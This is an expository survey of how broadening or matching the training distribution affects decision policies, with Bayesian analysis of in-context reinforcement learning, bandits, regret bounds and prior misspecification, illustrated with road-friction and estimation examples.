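# Broad or matched training environments for learned decision policies: effects on robustness and in-distribution performance

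## What it means to broaden the training environments

A decision policy is a rule that turns what a system has observed into its next action, such as how hard a car should brake or which of several treatments a clinic should try. Engineers often train policies in simulation, where data are easy to collect and crashes are harmless, but someone must choose each simulator's settings, such as road friction. The friction coefficient is the greatest force along the road that a tyre can transmit, divided by the load pressing the tyre down. *Static and Kinetic Friction*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, gives approximate static values of 1.0 for a tyre on concrete, 0.6 on a wet road and 0.3 on snow. The customary figure for ice is 0.10, although *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) reports large variation between tests.

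Suppose a designer expects a car to drive in a city with a mild climate. For each training episode (one simulated drive), the simulator could draw a friction value evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, or from 0.1 to 1.0 to allow for a rare frost. The wider range includes ice, but only 44% of the episodes would then take place on the kind of roads where the car will do nearly all its driving. When does widening the range improve performance in unexpected conditions, and how much does it reduce performance in the expected ones?

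Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, varied the simulated tyre friction when training a policy for a one-eighth-scale racing car. They multiplied the friction by a random factor with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. Larger standard deviations tended to give slower laps and smaller departures from the track. Designers constantly choose how broad to make training but seldom study that choice for its own sake. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, argue that no work on in-context reinforcement learning, where a model learns a new task from its interaction history alone, has made the design of the training distribution a primary objective. Their prototype does not settle when a designed distribution helps and when it misleads.

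### Environments, priors and regret

An environment fully specifies how the world responds to a policy's actions, what the policy can observe, and what reward it receives. Researchers usually index environments by a parameter $\theta$. In robotics, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, list masses, friction coefficients and time delays among the typical parameters. The formal framework in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps $\theta$ constant within an episode and lets it vary between episodes. The policy may or may not have direct access to $\theta$. It usually has no direct access to friction. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that a vehicle can generally observe the available friction only at the limit of its tyres' grip. A car cruising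 on a straight road therefore collects little evidence about the surface, and its best evidence may be a skid from two minutes earlier.

The environment family is the set of environments the policy may encounter in deployment, each with a probability $q(\theta)$. The training prior $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which the designer draws training environments. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also separates the training distribution from the deployment distribution. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a belief held before seeing any evidence. The term fits here because a well-trained adaptive model behaves as if $p$ were its belief at the start of each episode.

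A matched prior equals $q$. A broadened prior gives unusual environments more probability than $q$ does. The support of a prior is the set of environments to which it gives non-zero probability or density. For example, a friction of 0.3 is in the support of the prior over the range from 0.1 to 1.0, but not in the support of the prior over the range from 0.6 to 1.0.

Regret measures how much reward a policy loses for not knowing $\theta$. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, use the standard definition, here without the side information that their version also allows:

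$$\text{Reg}(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(a^*_\theta)-r_\theta(a_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes at step $t$, $r_\theta$ is the expected reward in environment $\theta$, and $a^*_\theta$ is the action that somebody with full knowledge of $\theta$ would take. Even an excellent learner incurs some regret, because finding out which environment it is in takes time. The in-distribution cost of broadening is then a difference between two averages over the expected environments:

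$$C=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\text{Reg}(\pi_{\text{broadened}};\theta)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\text{Reg}(\pi_{\text{matched}};\theta)\right]$$

If training found the policy with the lowest average regret under $q$, then $C$ could never be negative. Broadening is therefore justified only if the designer has estimated $q$ badly, cares more about rare disasters than about the average, or has a training method that fails to find that policy.

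### Four changes that share one name

"More diverse training" can mean at least four things, and they have different effects on the prior.

A designer can widen the range of a parameter, as in the friction example. This adds environments to the support and makes the old ones less probable, since the total probability must still be one.

Heavier tails make extreme values more common in training without changing the distribution's support. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study priors from the Student-t family, whose density falls off in proportion to $1/|\theta|^{v+1}$ for large $|\theta|$, where $v$ is the number of degrees of freedom. A smaller $v$ means a heavier tail, and an infinite $v$ gives the normal distribution. With $v=3$, about 2.8% of draws land more than four scale units from the centre, against roughly 0.006% for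 the normal. Both distributions cover the whole number line, and most draws still fall near the middle.

Some unexpected conditions cannot be represented by changing the value of an existing parameter. No friction coefficient describes a car towing a trailer, so a designer who wants trailers in training has to add a new family of environments. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent on hundreds of tasks from several domains. When training includes more families, the model may also have to infer which kind of environment it is in before it can estimate any parameter.

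Finally, a designer can keep the same distribution and draw more distinct environments from it. The games in the Procgen benchmark generate levels from random seeds, and the usual protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full distribution. Training on 2,000 levels instead would represent that distribution better without broadening it. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varies the number of distinct training tasks for transformers that predict the outputs of linear functions. Once that number passed a threshold, somewhere below $2^{15}$, the transformers solved new tasks from the same distribution optimally.

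Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the width of the training distribution and the number of tasks separately. Each task was a direction in space, and the width was that of the cone of allowed directions. They trained 480 models, covering every combination of twelve widths and ten numbers of distinct tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Both quantities affected whether a model could handle directions outside the cone. A claim that "task diversity" helped is therefore hard to interpret without both the width and the number of tasks.

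### Rare environments and absent ones

Researchers also use "out of distribution" both for conditions that are rare under the training prior and for conditions to which it gives zero probability, and Bayes' rule gives very different results in the two cases. Suppose the prior gives icy roads a probability of 1%, and a certain kind of skid is 200 times as likely on ice as on any other surface. After one skid the probability of ice is 67%, and after a second, independent one it is 99.8%. The evidence overcomes the low prior, but with a delay. If the prior gives ice a probability of zero, the probability stays at zero however many skids occur.

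Testing on rare environments measures how quickly a model can move away from its prior. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) treats a change in how common each environment is as reweighting. A frozen controller behaves the same way in a given environment however often it occurs, so a new distribution changes only the average over environments.

Goddard and colleagues point out that the ideal Bayesian predictor for their problem can never estimate a direction outside the training cone, because such directions lie outside the prior's support. At best, it chooses the nearest direction inside. Yet transformers trained on a cone with a half-angle of about 120° or more predicted well over the entire sphere. The Bayesian account does not explain this result, which is evidence about how the network extrapolates.

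The range of each parameter also may not show which environments training covered. In an example from the survey of zero-shot generalisation, a policy is trained with friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. An environment with both at 0.5 is outside the training distribution, even though each value appeared in training.

### The bandit and the decision-pretrained transformer

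The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, is the simplest task in which a policy has to learn while it acts. On each turn, the policy picks one of several arms and receives a noisy reward. Nothing else in the world changes. The task is difficult because testing a doubtful arm uses a turn that the policy could have spent on the best arm found so far.

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used five-armed bandits, drawing each arm's mean reward uniformly from 0 to 1 and adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best arm has a mean of 0.83 on average, so picking at random loses about a third of a point per turn, or 167 points of regret over 500 turns. The training prior affects how a learner should interpret every reward. If the first pull of an arm gives a reward of 1.4, Bayes' rule under this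 prior puts the arm's mean at about 0.86, because no mean can exceed 1 and the rest must be noise. If the means had ranged from −1 to 2, the same reward would imply a mean of about 1.38.

A decision sequence model is a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) or a recurrent network that reads past observations, actions and rewards and outputs the next action. Lee and colleagues' decision-pretrained transformer is an early and unusually simple example. To create each training history, the experimenters drew an environment from the training prior, here a bandit with five arms and a mean reward for each. They then used a data-collecting rule to choose up to 500 arms and recorded each choice and its reward. They randomized the rule too, so that some histories spread their pulls across the arms and others favoured one. Because they knew the true means from the simulator,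 they could label each history with the arm that had the highest mean reward. The network was trained on these labels by ordinary supervised learning. It output a probability for every arm from each partial history, and its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct arm. For tasks without an available exact solution, Lee and colleagues took the labels from a separately trained agent.

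The weights stay frozen in deployment. The history starts empty, and at each step the model samples an arm from its output probabilities, then the arm and its reward are added to the history. Behaviour changes only because the input grows, which is what in-context adaptation means. Training includes no instruction to explore and no explicit prior, but the loss is lowest when the model gives each arm the probability that it is best, given the history and the training prior. Sampling from those probabilities is posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, which draws an environment from the current belief and acts optimally for it. Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence for a model that fits its training distribution exactly.

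Their regret bound for finite environments also shows how an environment that is rare in training differs from one that is absent. The bound grows in proportion to the largest ratio of any environment's probability in testing to its probability in training. If a snowy environment made up 1% of training and 20% of testing, the largest ratio would be at least 20. If snow appeared in testing but never in training, the ratio would be infinite and the bound would give no guarantee.

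A policy that acts only on its current observation has to use one compromise in all the environments it cannot distinguish from that observation, whereas a decision sequence model can start cautiously and adjust as it learns more about its environment. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute their racing policy's slow laps to this lack of memory, so the slowdown they measured may not apply to a model that adapts.

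### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of broadening, an experimenter trains the same model twice with the same budget, changing only the training prior, and scores both versions in and out of distribution. The rule that generates the training histories must also stay the same. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule produces the histories seen in training, while the model's own choices produce those seen in deployment. This mismatch arises even when the environments match, and it is unrelated to how broad the prior is.

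*SceneFactory* (2026) uses its driving simulator to compare a policy trained with wet roads in 10% of its simulated worlds with a policy trained only on dry asphalt. Both had the same vehicle, reward, learning settings and roughly 314 million training steps. But the first policy also received a description of the road surface at every step, while the second received a constant, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training on wet roads from the effect of receiving information about the road surface. In the hardest rain, with friction near 0.001, both policies succeeded about 8% of the time, but this reveals little about either training distribution because steering was impossible on such a road.

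Tests can also be too easy. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), a model trained on transition probabilities from 0.5 to 1 stayed within 7% of the optimum when tested on probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5, entirely outside its training range. The paper warns that the new tasks may have been easier because their states changed less often. For the same reason, a small drop from training score to test score proves little, and the survey of zero-shot generalisation notes that a policy that acts at random shows no drop at all. The informative comparison is between the broadly trained model and the matched one in the same environment.

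The choice of test environments depends on both models' training ranges. Friction of 0.1 lies outside the narrow range of the opening example and inside the wide one, so a score there measures the benefit of including that value in training. Friction of 0.05 lies outside both, so a score there compares how well the two models extrapolate. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar protocol for six simulated control tasks, with parameters fixed at their defaults, drawn from a range around the defaults, or drawn from more extreme ranges on either side. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) goes further by reporting scores below and above the training range separately. The direction matters for friction because a surface that is more slippery than expected causes much bigger problems than one with more grip.

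With separate scores, a designer can work out how common unexpected environments must be for broadening to lower average regret. Let $C$ be the regret that broadening adds in-distribution, meaning in the environments the designer expected, $G$ the regret it removes in unexpected ones, and $\varepsilon$ the share of actual use that falls in unexpected ones. Broadening lowers average regret when $\varepsilon G > (1-\varepsilon)C$. If it adds 2 points of regret in expected environments and removes 50 in unexpected ones, average regret falls when more than one drive in 26 takes place in an unexpected environment.

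## How a sequence model absorbs its training distribution

A decision sequence model can learn its training prior only from how often each best action appears with each kind of history. Suppose many training drives begin with the same small skid, and 30% of those drives are on ice. The model then minimizes its training loss by treating such a skid as a 30% chance of ice. If the designer had simulated ice less often, the model would infer a lower chance of ice from the same skid and drive faster after it.

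In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, Bayes' rule gives each environment a probability $P(\theta\mid H)\propto p(\theta)\,P(H\mid\theta)$ after a history $H$, where $p$ is the training prior. The ideal model then outputs

$$a(H)=\arg\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P(\theta\mid H)}\left[\ell(a,a^*_\theta)\right]$$

where the loss $\ell$ compares the output with the best action. This output is optimal for each history separately, so it also gives the lowest average loss over any collection of histories. The prior and the history determine the model's belief, and the loss determines how the model turns that belief into an action.

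### What each loss produces

With a fixed menu of actions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the same negative logarithm that trained the decision-pretrained transformer. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability, given the history, that action $j$ is best, and let $p_j$ be the model's output for it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_j \pi_j\log p_j=-\sum_j \pi_j\log \pi_j+\sum_j \pi_j\log\frac{\pi_j}{p_j}$$

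The model cannot change the first part. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when $p_j=\pi_j$ for every action. The ideal model therefore outputs the posterior probabilities, and sampling an action from them is posterior sampling.

Squared error suits actions on a continuous scale, such as prices. Its expected value is $(a-\mathbb{E}[a^*_\theta\mid H])^2$ plus the posterior variance of $a^*_\theta$. The model's output $a$ does not affect this variance, so the best output is the posterior mean of the optimal action. Under absolute error, the best output is the posterior median, because a slight increase from there is equally likely to raise or lower the error.

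Suppose the best speed is 50 km/h on a dry road and 20 km/h on ice, and the history implies a 30% chance of ice. A model trained with cross-entropy on a fixed set of speeds chooses 50 with probability 70% and 20 with probability 30%. One trained with squared error chooses 41, which is too fast for ice and needlessly slow for a dry road. One trained with absolute error chooses 50, because the road is more likely dry than not.

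The loss therefore affects how much broadening changes behaviour. If the matched prior had implied a 2% chance of ice after the same history, the squared-error model would have driven at 49.4 km/h instead of 41. The cross-entropy model would have chosen the icy speed one time in 50 instead of three times in ten. The absolute-error model would have driven at 50 under both priors, so adding icy simulations would have changed nothing at this point in the drive.

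These losses are reasonable substitutes for regret. Wang and colleagues show that in a multi-armed bandit, the expected regret on one turn is at most the largest gap between arms multiplied by the cross-entropy loss. They prove similar bounds for squared error in pricing and for absolute error in linear bandits, where the average reward is a linear function of the action. But these bounds help only if the loss becomes small, which requires the history to reveal the environment.

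### A policy that never finds out

Wang and colleagues construct a linear bandit in which a squared-error model learns nothing. Each action is a point in the unit disc, as in their experiments. The average reward is the point's first coordinate in the first environment and its second coordinate in the second, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 added to every reward. The two environments are equally likely. Their proof also allows the actions to fill a square, but then (1, 1) would be best in both environments and the policy would have nothing to learn. On the disc, the best actions are (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 1) in the second, and each earns an average reward of 1 there.

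On the first turn the posterior mean is (½, ½). This action earns ½ on average in both environments, with the same noise, so each possible reward is as likely in one as in the other. The odds therefore stay even under Bayes' rule, and the model chooses (½, ½) again on every later turn. It loses half a point per turn, for a regret of $T/2$ after $T$ turns. Uneven odds help only a little, because at 60 to 40 the model plays (0.6, 0.4), whose average rewards in the two environments differ by just 0.2.

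A posterior sampler plays either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each action earns an average of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so every reward gives the sampler information about which environment it is in. In this bandit, the sampler's total regret is about 3 points however long it plays, while the averaging model loses 50 points in 100 turns.

A seller can face the same problem. In a second example, demand at price $a$ is either $2-a$ or $0.8-0.2a$, plus noise, and the best prices are 1 and 2, respectively. At the average of these prices, 1.5, the seller expects to sell half a unit in both cases, so the seller never learns from the sales figures which demand curve is correct.

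A broader prior leaves the model less certain at the start. A model trained with squared error takes no action to reduce that uncertainty, so the broader prior does not make up for its lack of exploration. A model trained with cross-entropy spreads its choices over more actions when it is less certain, so it automatically explores more under a broader prior. Some of that exploration is wasted in the expected environments.

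In practice, Wang and colleagues never observed a trained transformer stuck in this way. They attribute this to errors in the network's imitation of the ideal rule, which make it explore by accident. Under simplifying assumptions, they bound regret by two terms. The first is the reward lost to these errors per turn, multiplied by $T$. The second is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible environments, divided by the information that each turn provides. In a 20-armed bandit with four possible environments, their transformer had lower regret than exact posterior sampling, which explored more than such an easy problem required.

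Minimizing prediction loss is different from minimizing regret, so even perfect training on a matched prior does not generally find the policy with the lowest regret. The in-distribution cost $C$ can therefore be negative, because a broadened prior could in principle reduce regret even in the expected environments, for instance by making an overly greedy model explore.

### Histories from another policy

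The histories a model creates in deployment can differ greatly from those a data-collecting policy created for its training. A policy that picks at random among 20 arms will pull one particular arm ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts, but a deployed model that has found the best arm routinely repeats it that often. The ideal rule would handle such a history correctly, but a real network is reliable only on histories that resemble its training data. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting extra loss by a term that grows with the horizon and with the distance between the two distributions of histories.

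More varied environments do not close this gap, because the collecting policy would still pull arms at random in each of them. Wang and colleagues propose adding histories that the model generates itself. They first trained for 50 iterations on histories from the collecting policy. For the next 80 iterations, they let the current model act in newly sampled environments, labelled its histories with the optimal actions, and mixed these with the old data, normally in a ratio of two to one. Test regret was clearly lower than for models trained only on the original histories in pricing, linear bandits and a stock-ordering problem, and also for a decision-pretrained transformer on bandits. Results were similar when 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories came from the collecting policy, but worse at 90%.

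A second problem arises when the collecting policy has access to the optimal action. In most of these experiments, the collector took the optimal action and added random errors that became rarer over time, so roughly two thirds of the actions in a 100-step history were exactly optimal. A network could score well in training by finding the most common action and ignoring the rewards. In deployment, the model generates the history itself, so the most common action reflects only its own earlier choices.

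*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion: the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) locates the error in a single factor of Bayes' rule. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two possible updates are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid a,\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto p(\theta)\,P(o\mid a,\theta)$$

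The first update is correct when somebody who knew $\theta$ chose the action, and the second is correct when the model chose it, because the model's choice contains no information about $\theta$ beyond the preceding history. Suppose there are two arms, equally likely to be best, and the collector pulled the best one 80% of the time. A model that applies the first update to its own random pull assigns 80% probability to that arm being best, and 94% after pulling it again, even without seeing any reward.

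*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that retraining on data from the model's own policy removes this kind of delusion, which is another reason to mix in self-generated histories. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that mixing worked. Final performance was similar when they tried a collector that used only past rewards and so could not leak the answer. A fair comparison of two priors would apply the same mixing to both models.

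### How closely trained networks match the ideal

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how a transformer's training prior affects its loss. They trained one small model on sequences of coin flips whose bias was always 0.2 or 0.8, and another on biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, so the first model's prior was matched and the second's was broadened. Loss was measured in bits, and one extra bit means the model gave half as much probability to what happened. Over 256 predictions, the broadly trained model lost 2.293 bits more than the matched one. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits. The broadly trained model had absorbed its prior almost perfectly, and the prior's breadth added less than 0.01 bits of loss per prediction in this case.

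More complicated families required larger networks. In one test, each sequence followed two independent hidden patterns, and the model had to work out which symbols belonged to which. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's loss was 0.038 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. For two-layer transformers the gap was 0.134 and 0.143 bits, no better than for a method that ignored the hidden structure. For eight-layer transformers with more training, it was 0.040 bits. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their transformers' actions differed more from the ideal when there were more possible environments. A designer who broadens training by adding families may therefore need a bigger network for the model to behave as Bayes' rule predicts.

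Transformers can also reproduce whole posterior distributions. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on simulated data, then used a classifier to distinguish the transformers' posterior samples from those of a standard, much slower sampling method. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. On simulated data, the average score was 0.57 for factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden causes, but 0.83 for harder mixture models.

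Matching a posterior sampler's performance does not show that a network computes a posterior. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested decision-pretrained transformers for two properties that every posterior sampler must have. First, the order of past pulls in a bandit is irrelevant, so shuffling the history should not change the output. The transformers failed this test in all three kinds of bandit. Second, if a model generates many continuations of a history, its average later probability for an arm should equal its present one, because Bayesian updating does not shift beliefs in a predictable direction. The original model predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. Both failed, even where their decisions closely tracked Thompson sampling. These tests detect systematic differences from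 posterior sampling, but they do not show that the differences matter in expected environments, where the transformers performed well. However, a network that reaches good decisions by another method may not follow Bayes' rule when conditions change.

### When the prior is wrong but includes the truth

As the icy skids example showed, an ideal learner recovers from a poor prior as long as it gives the truth some probability. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do too. The models were given up to 100 examples of a noisy linear relationship and predicted both the next output and their own uncertainty. The noise level was usually near 1 in training but around 0.5, 2 or 4 in testing.

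The exact Bayesian predictor approached the correct level in all three cases, even though it still used the training prior. The transformers matched this predictor closely under the training distribution but diverged from it under large shifts. They diverged less when the shift was smaller or when they were trained on 65,536 distinct tasks instead of 4,096.

The training prior in this experiment was an inverse-gamma distribution, which covers every positive noise level, so none of the tests was outside its support. But it gives a noise level of 4 or more a probability of about one in $10^{17}$, so no training run would include such a task. The exact predictor can still use that tiny probability because it is computed from the formula for the prior, while the network learns only from samples.

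Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) describe the same blurred boundary in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*. As they made the input data less likely under the prior, but still within its support, their transformer moved away from the exact posterior and towards copying the nearest example. For a trained network, an environment that the prior allows but training never samples is therefore much like one the prior excludes. A designer who adds a long tail to the prior needs to check that training draws from that tail.

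Some mistakes in the prior also fade faster than others. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer for linear regression. The model depends less on the training distribution of tasks as histories get longer, but a change in the noise level leaves some of its trained parameters suboptimal. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer close to the exact predictor keeps its optimal learning rate under certain shifts. The proof assumes this closeness, which Liu and colleagues found broke down when the shift was large. Reuter and colleagues similarly found that results were stable under small shifts and grew worse as the shift increased.

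### When the truth lies outside the support

More data can make an ideal learner's predictions worse if its prior excludes the truth. In an example from Müller and colleagues, the prior allows a coin to land heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6, each equally likely, but the coin is fair. After five heads and five tails, the odds favour 0.6 by about two to one, and the average prediction is 0.498, close to the true 0.5. After 50 of each, the odds are nearly 800 to one and the prediction is 0.6, because the learner has become very confident in the closer of the two wrong values. Similarly, a car whose prior contains only dry and wet roads could become just as confident that an icy road is wet.

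Trained transformers can fail in the same way as an ideal Bayesian predictor when the data don't fit the training family. Feder and Urbanke trained a model on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of independent coordinates, then shuffled the symbols' labels without signaling the change, so that no source in the training family fitted the data. They calculated from the training family alone that a Bayesian predictor would still have an extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol however long the sequence ran. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 bits for the transformer.

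In another case, departing from Bayes' rule helped. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on sine waves and straight lines, then tested it on a sloping sine wave, which was neither. As the number of data points grew, the exact posterior's prediction went from good to wrong, while the network kept predicting a sloping sine. This success, like that of Goddard and colleagues' transformers outside their training cone, depends on how each network extrapolates, which the training prior does not determine.

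Even copies of the same network can generalize differently. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1, changing only the random seed. All of them learned the two training points, but they disagreed widely about the inputs in between. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the predictions between the two points much more consistent.

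## The costs of a prior that is too narrow or too wide

For an ideal learner, broadening the prior can never lower the average loss in the expected environments, so it can help only when the designer has misjudged those environments or when a rare one matters greatly. A problem with an exact solution shows the size of both the harm and the benefit.

### Estimating one number

Suppose an unknown quantity $t$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner receives one measurement $x$, which is $t$ plus normal noise with variance 1, and has to guess $t$. If the learner assumes that $t$ has variance $v$, its best guess under squared error is $wx$, where $w=v/(v+1)$. A wider assumed prior puts more weight on the measurement. For a given $t$, the expected squared error is

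$$(1-w)^2\,t^2+w^2$$

The first term comes from pulling the guess towards zero, and it grows with $t$. The second comes from the noise and is the same for every $t$. Since $t^2$ averages 1 under the true distribution, the average error is $(1-w)^2+w^2$.

| Assumed variance | Weight $w$ | Average error | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=4$ | Average error with ten measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
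| 1/4 (narrow) | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 10.28 | 0.133 |
| 1 (matched) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 0.091 |
| 4 (wide) | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.096 |

With one measurement, both wrong priors raise the average error by 36%. The narrow prior beats the matched one when $|t|$ is below about 0.73, which happens 54% of the time. It lowers the error by at most 0.21 in that range, but the error it adds outside the range has no upper limit. The wide prior beats the matched one only when $|t|$ exceeds about 1.36, which happens 17% of the time, but its error is never more than 0.39 higher.

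If the designer is right about the variance, a value beyond 4 in either direction occurs about once in 16,000 draws, so the large reduction in error at $t=4$ hardly matters. But some share of actual use might instead have $t=4$, with the rest following the expected distribution. The wide prior adds 0.18 to the error in the expected cases and removes 2.97 in the cases with $t=4$, so it lowers the overall average error once those cases exceed 5.7% of use.

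More measurements reduce the excess error from both the wide and the narrow prior, but at different rates. With ten measurements, the wide prior's average error is about 5% above the matched prior's, and the narrow prior's is 46% above. With a hundred, the differences are 0.6% and 8%. But more measurements also shrink the benefit of a wide prior, because the matched prior then performs better at $t=4$ too. The break-even share with ten measurements is 4.2%, not much lower than before. A small percentage increase in in-distribution error therefore does not show that broadening the prior is worthwhile.

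Uncertainty about the true distribution is a separate reason to broaden the prior. Suppose the designer knows only that the true variance is equally likely to be 1/4 or 4. Assuming 1/4 gives an average error of 1.40 over the two possibilities, while assuming 4 gives 0.73. The best single normal prior has a variance of 2.125, the average of the two, and gives an error of 0.68. Large values of $t$ dominate the squared error, so uncertainty about the scale favours a wider prior. A prior that mixes the two possibilities would do better still.

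### When the learner chooses what it observes

In this example, the learner receives the measurements regardless of what it assumes. But a policy that acts receives evidence only about the actions it takes, and it may never try an action that looks poor.

Suppose a learner knows that one arm of a bandit gives an average reward of 2. A second arm gives an average reward of $t$, with $t$ distributed as before, so it is better in only 2.3% of tasks. On each turn, a posterior sampler tries the second arm with the probability that $t$ exceeds 2 under its prior, and this probability stays the same until the first trial. With the matched prior, the first trial comes after 44 turns on average. With an assumed standard deviation of 2, the average is about six turns, and with 0.5 it is about 32,000.

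With the wide prior, the sampler loses about 2 points each time it tries the second arm, but it soon corrects the mistake. A single reward of 0 from that arm cuts the chance of another trial from 16% to 1.3%. The narrow prior keeps the sampler from trying the second arm, so it doesn't observe the rewards that would correct its mistake. If that arm actually gives a reward of 3, the sampler loses a point on every turn, possibly for the entire task.

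Under posterior sampling with a correct prior, an action with less than a $1/T$ chance of being best is tried less than once on average over $T$ turns. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect screening. Screening is valuable when the prior is right. With 1,000 actions, 10,000 turns and rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound on average regret per turn is 0.59 if every action remains plausible, but 0.18 if the prior leaves only 20 plausible actions. When the prior wrongly gives an action too low a chance of being best, screening cuts off the data about that action.

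A designer can limit this damage without broadening the whole prior. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a system that sends each user's prompt to one of several language models and learns which is worth its price. When a new model is added, strong beliefs about the existing ones can leave it untried, so the system first sends it 20 prompts unconditionally. In simulations, the system adopted a good, cheap new model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and it rejected a bad one every time. Forced trials work here because the operator knows which action is new, but they are less practical when any of a thousand old actions might have been wrongly dismissed.

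### Bounds on the cost of a wrong prior

How much can a wrong prior cost a posterior sampler? Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, answered this for two actions and two possible models of the rewards. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the true model. Over $T$ turns, the worst-case regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T/p}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is small,}\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)T}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is close to 1.}$$

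They proved matching lower bounds, so neither rate can improve in general.

Liu and Li's worst case for small $p$ shows where the $1/p$ comes from. The second action gives the same reward under both models. The first gives slightly more than the second under the true model and slightly less under the other. Only the first action is informative, and the sampler initially chooses it with probability $p$. They set the difference in reward between the actions to $\Delta=1/\sqrt{8pT}$. Telling the models apart then takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2=8pT$ trials of the first action, which would need about $8T$ turns at that rate. The task ends before then, and the sampler loses $\Delta$ on nearly every turn, for a total of about $\sqrt{T/(8p)}$.

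Suppose a designer raises the prior probability of an unexpected model from 1% to 10% in a task of 1,000 turns. Leaving out constants, the worst-case regret falls from 316 to 100 if the unexpected model is true, and the regret rises from about 3 to 10 if the expected model is true. Both change by the same factor, but the decrease is about 216 points and the increase is only about 7.

Early bad luck is also more dangerous when the true model has a low prior probability. Liu and Li proved that the expected inverse of the true model's posterior probability stays constant over time. A true model that starts at 1% therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to 0.1%, compared with at most one in 500 for a model that starts at 50%. They conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general.

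Designers rarely choose between just two models. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a bound for any pair of priors. They measured the distance between priors by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. If the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most $B$, the wrong prior changes the total expected reward over $T$ turns by at most

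$$2T^2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\text{true},\text{assumed})$$

The square arises because the two samplers can choose differently on any turn, and each difference can change the reward by up to $B$ on every remaining turn. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the worst priors produce this quadratic growth. But the total reward cannot change by more than $TB$, so the bound is informative only when the total variation is below $1/(2T)$, which is 5% for a task of ten turns and 0.5% for one of a hundred.

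Cai and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true prior to the assumed one. For $K$ independent actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per turn is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{assumed})}$$

The first term is the usual loss from having to learn, which vanishes as the task length $T$ grows, and the second is the loss from using the wrong prior, which does not depend on $T$.

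This divergence treats narrow and wide errors differently. For a true standard deviation of 1 and an assumed one of $s$, both with mean 0, it equals

$$\ln s+\frac{1}{2s^2}-\frac12$$

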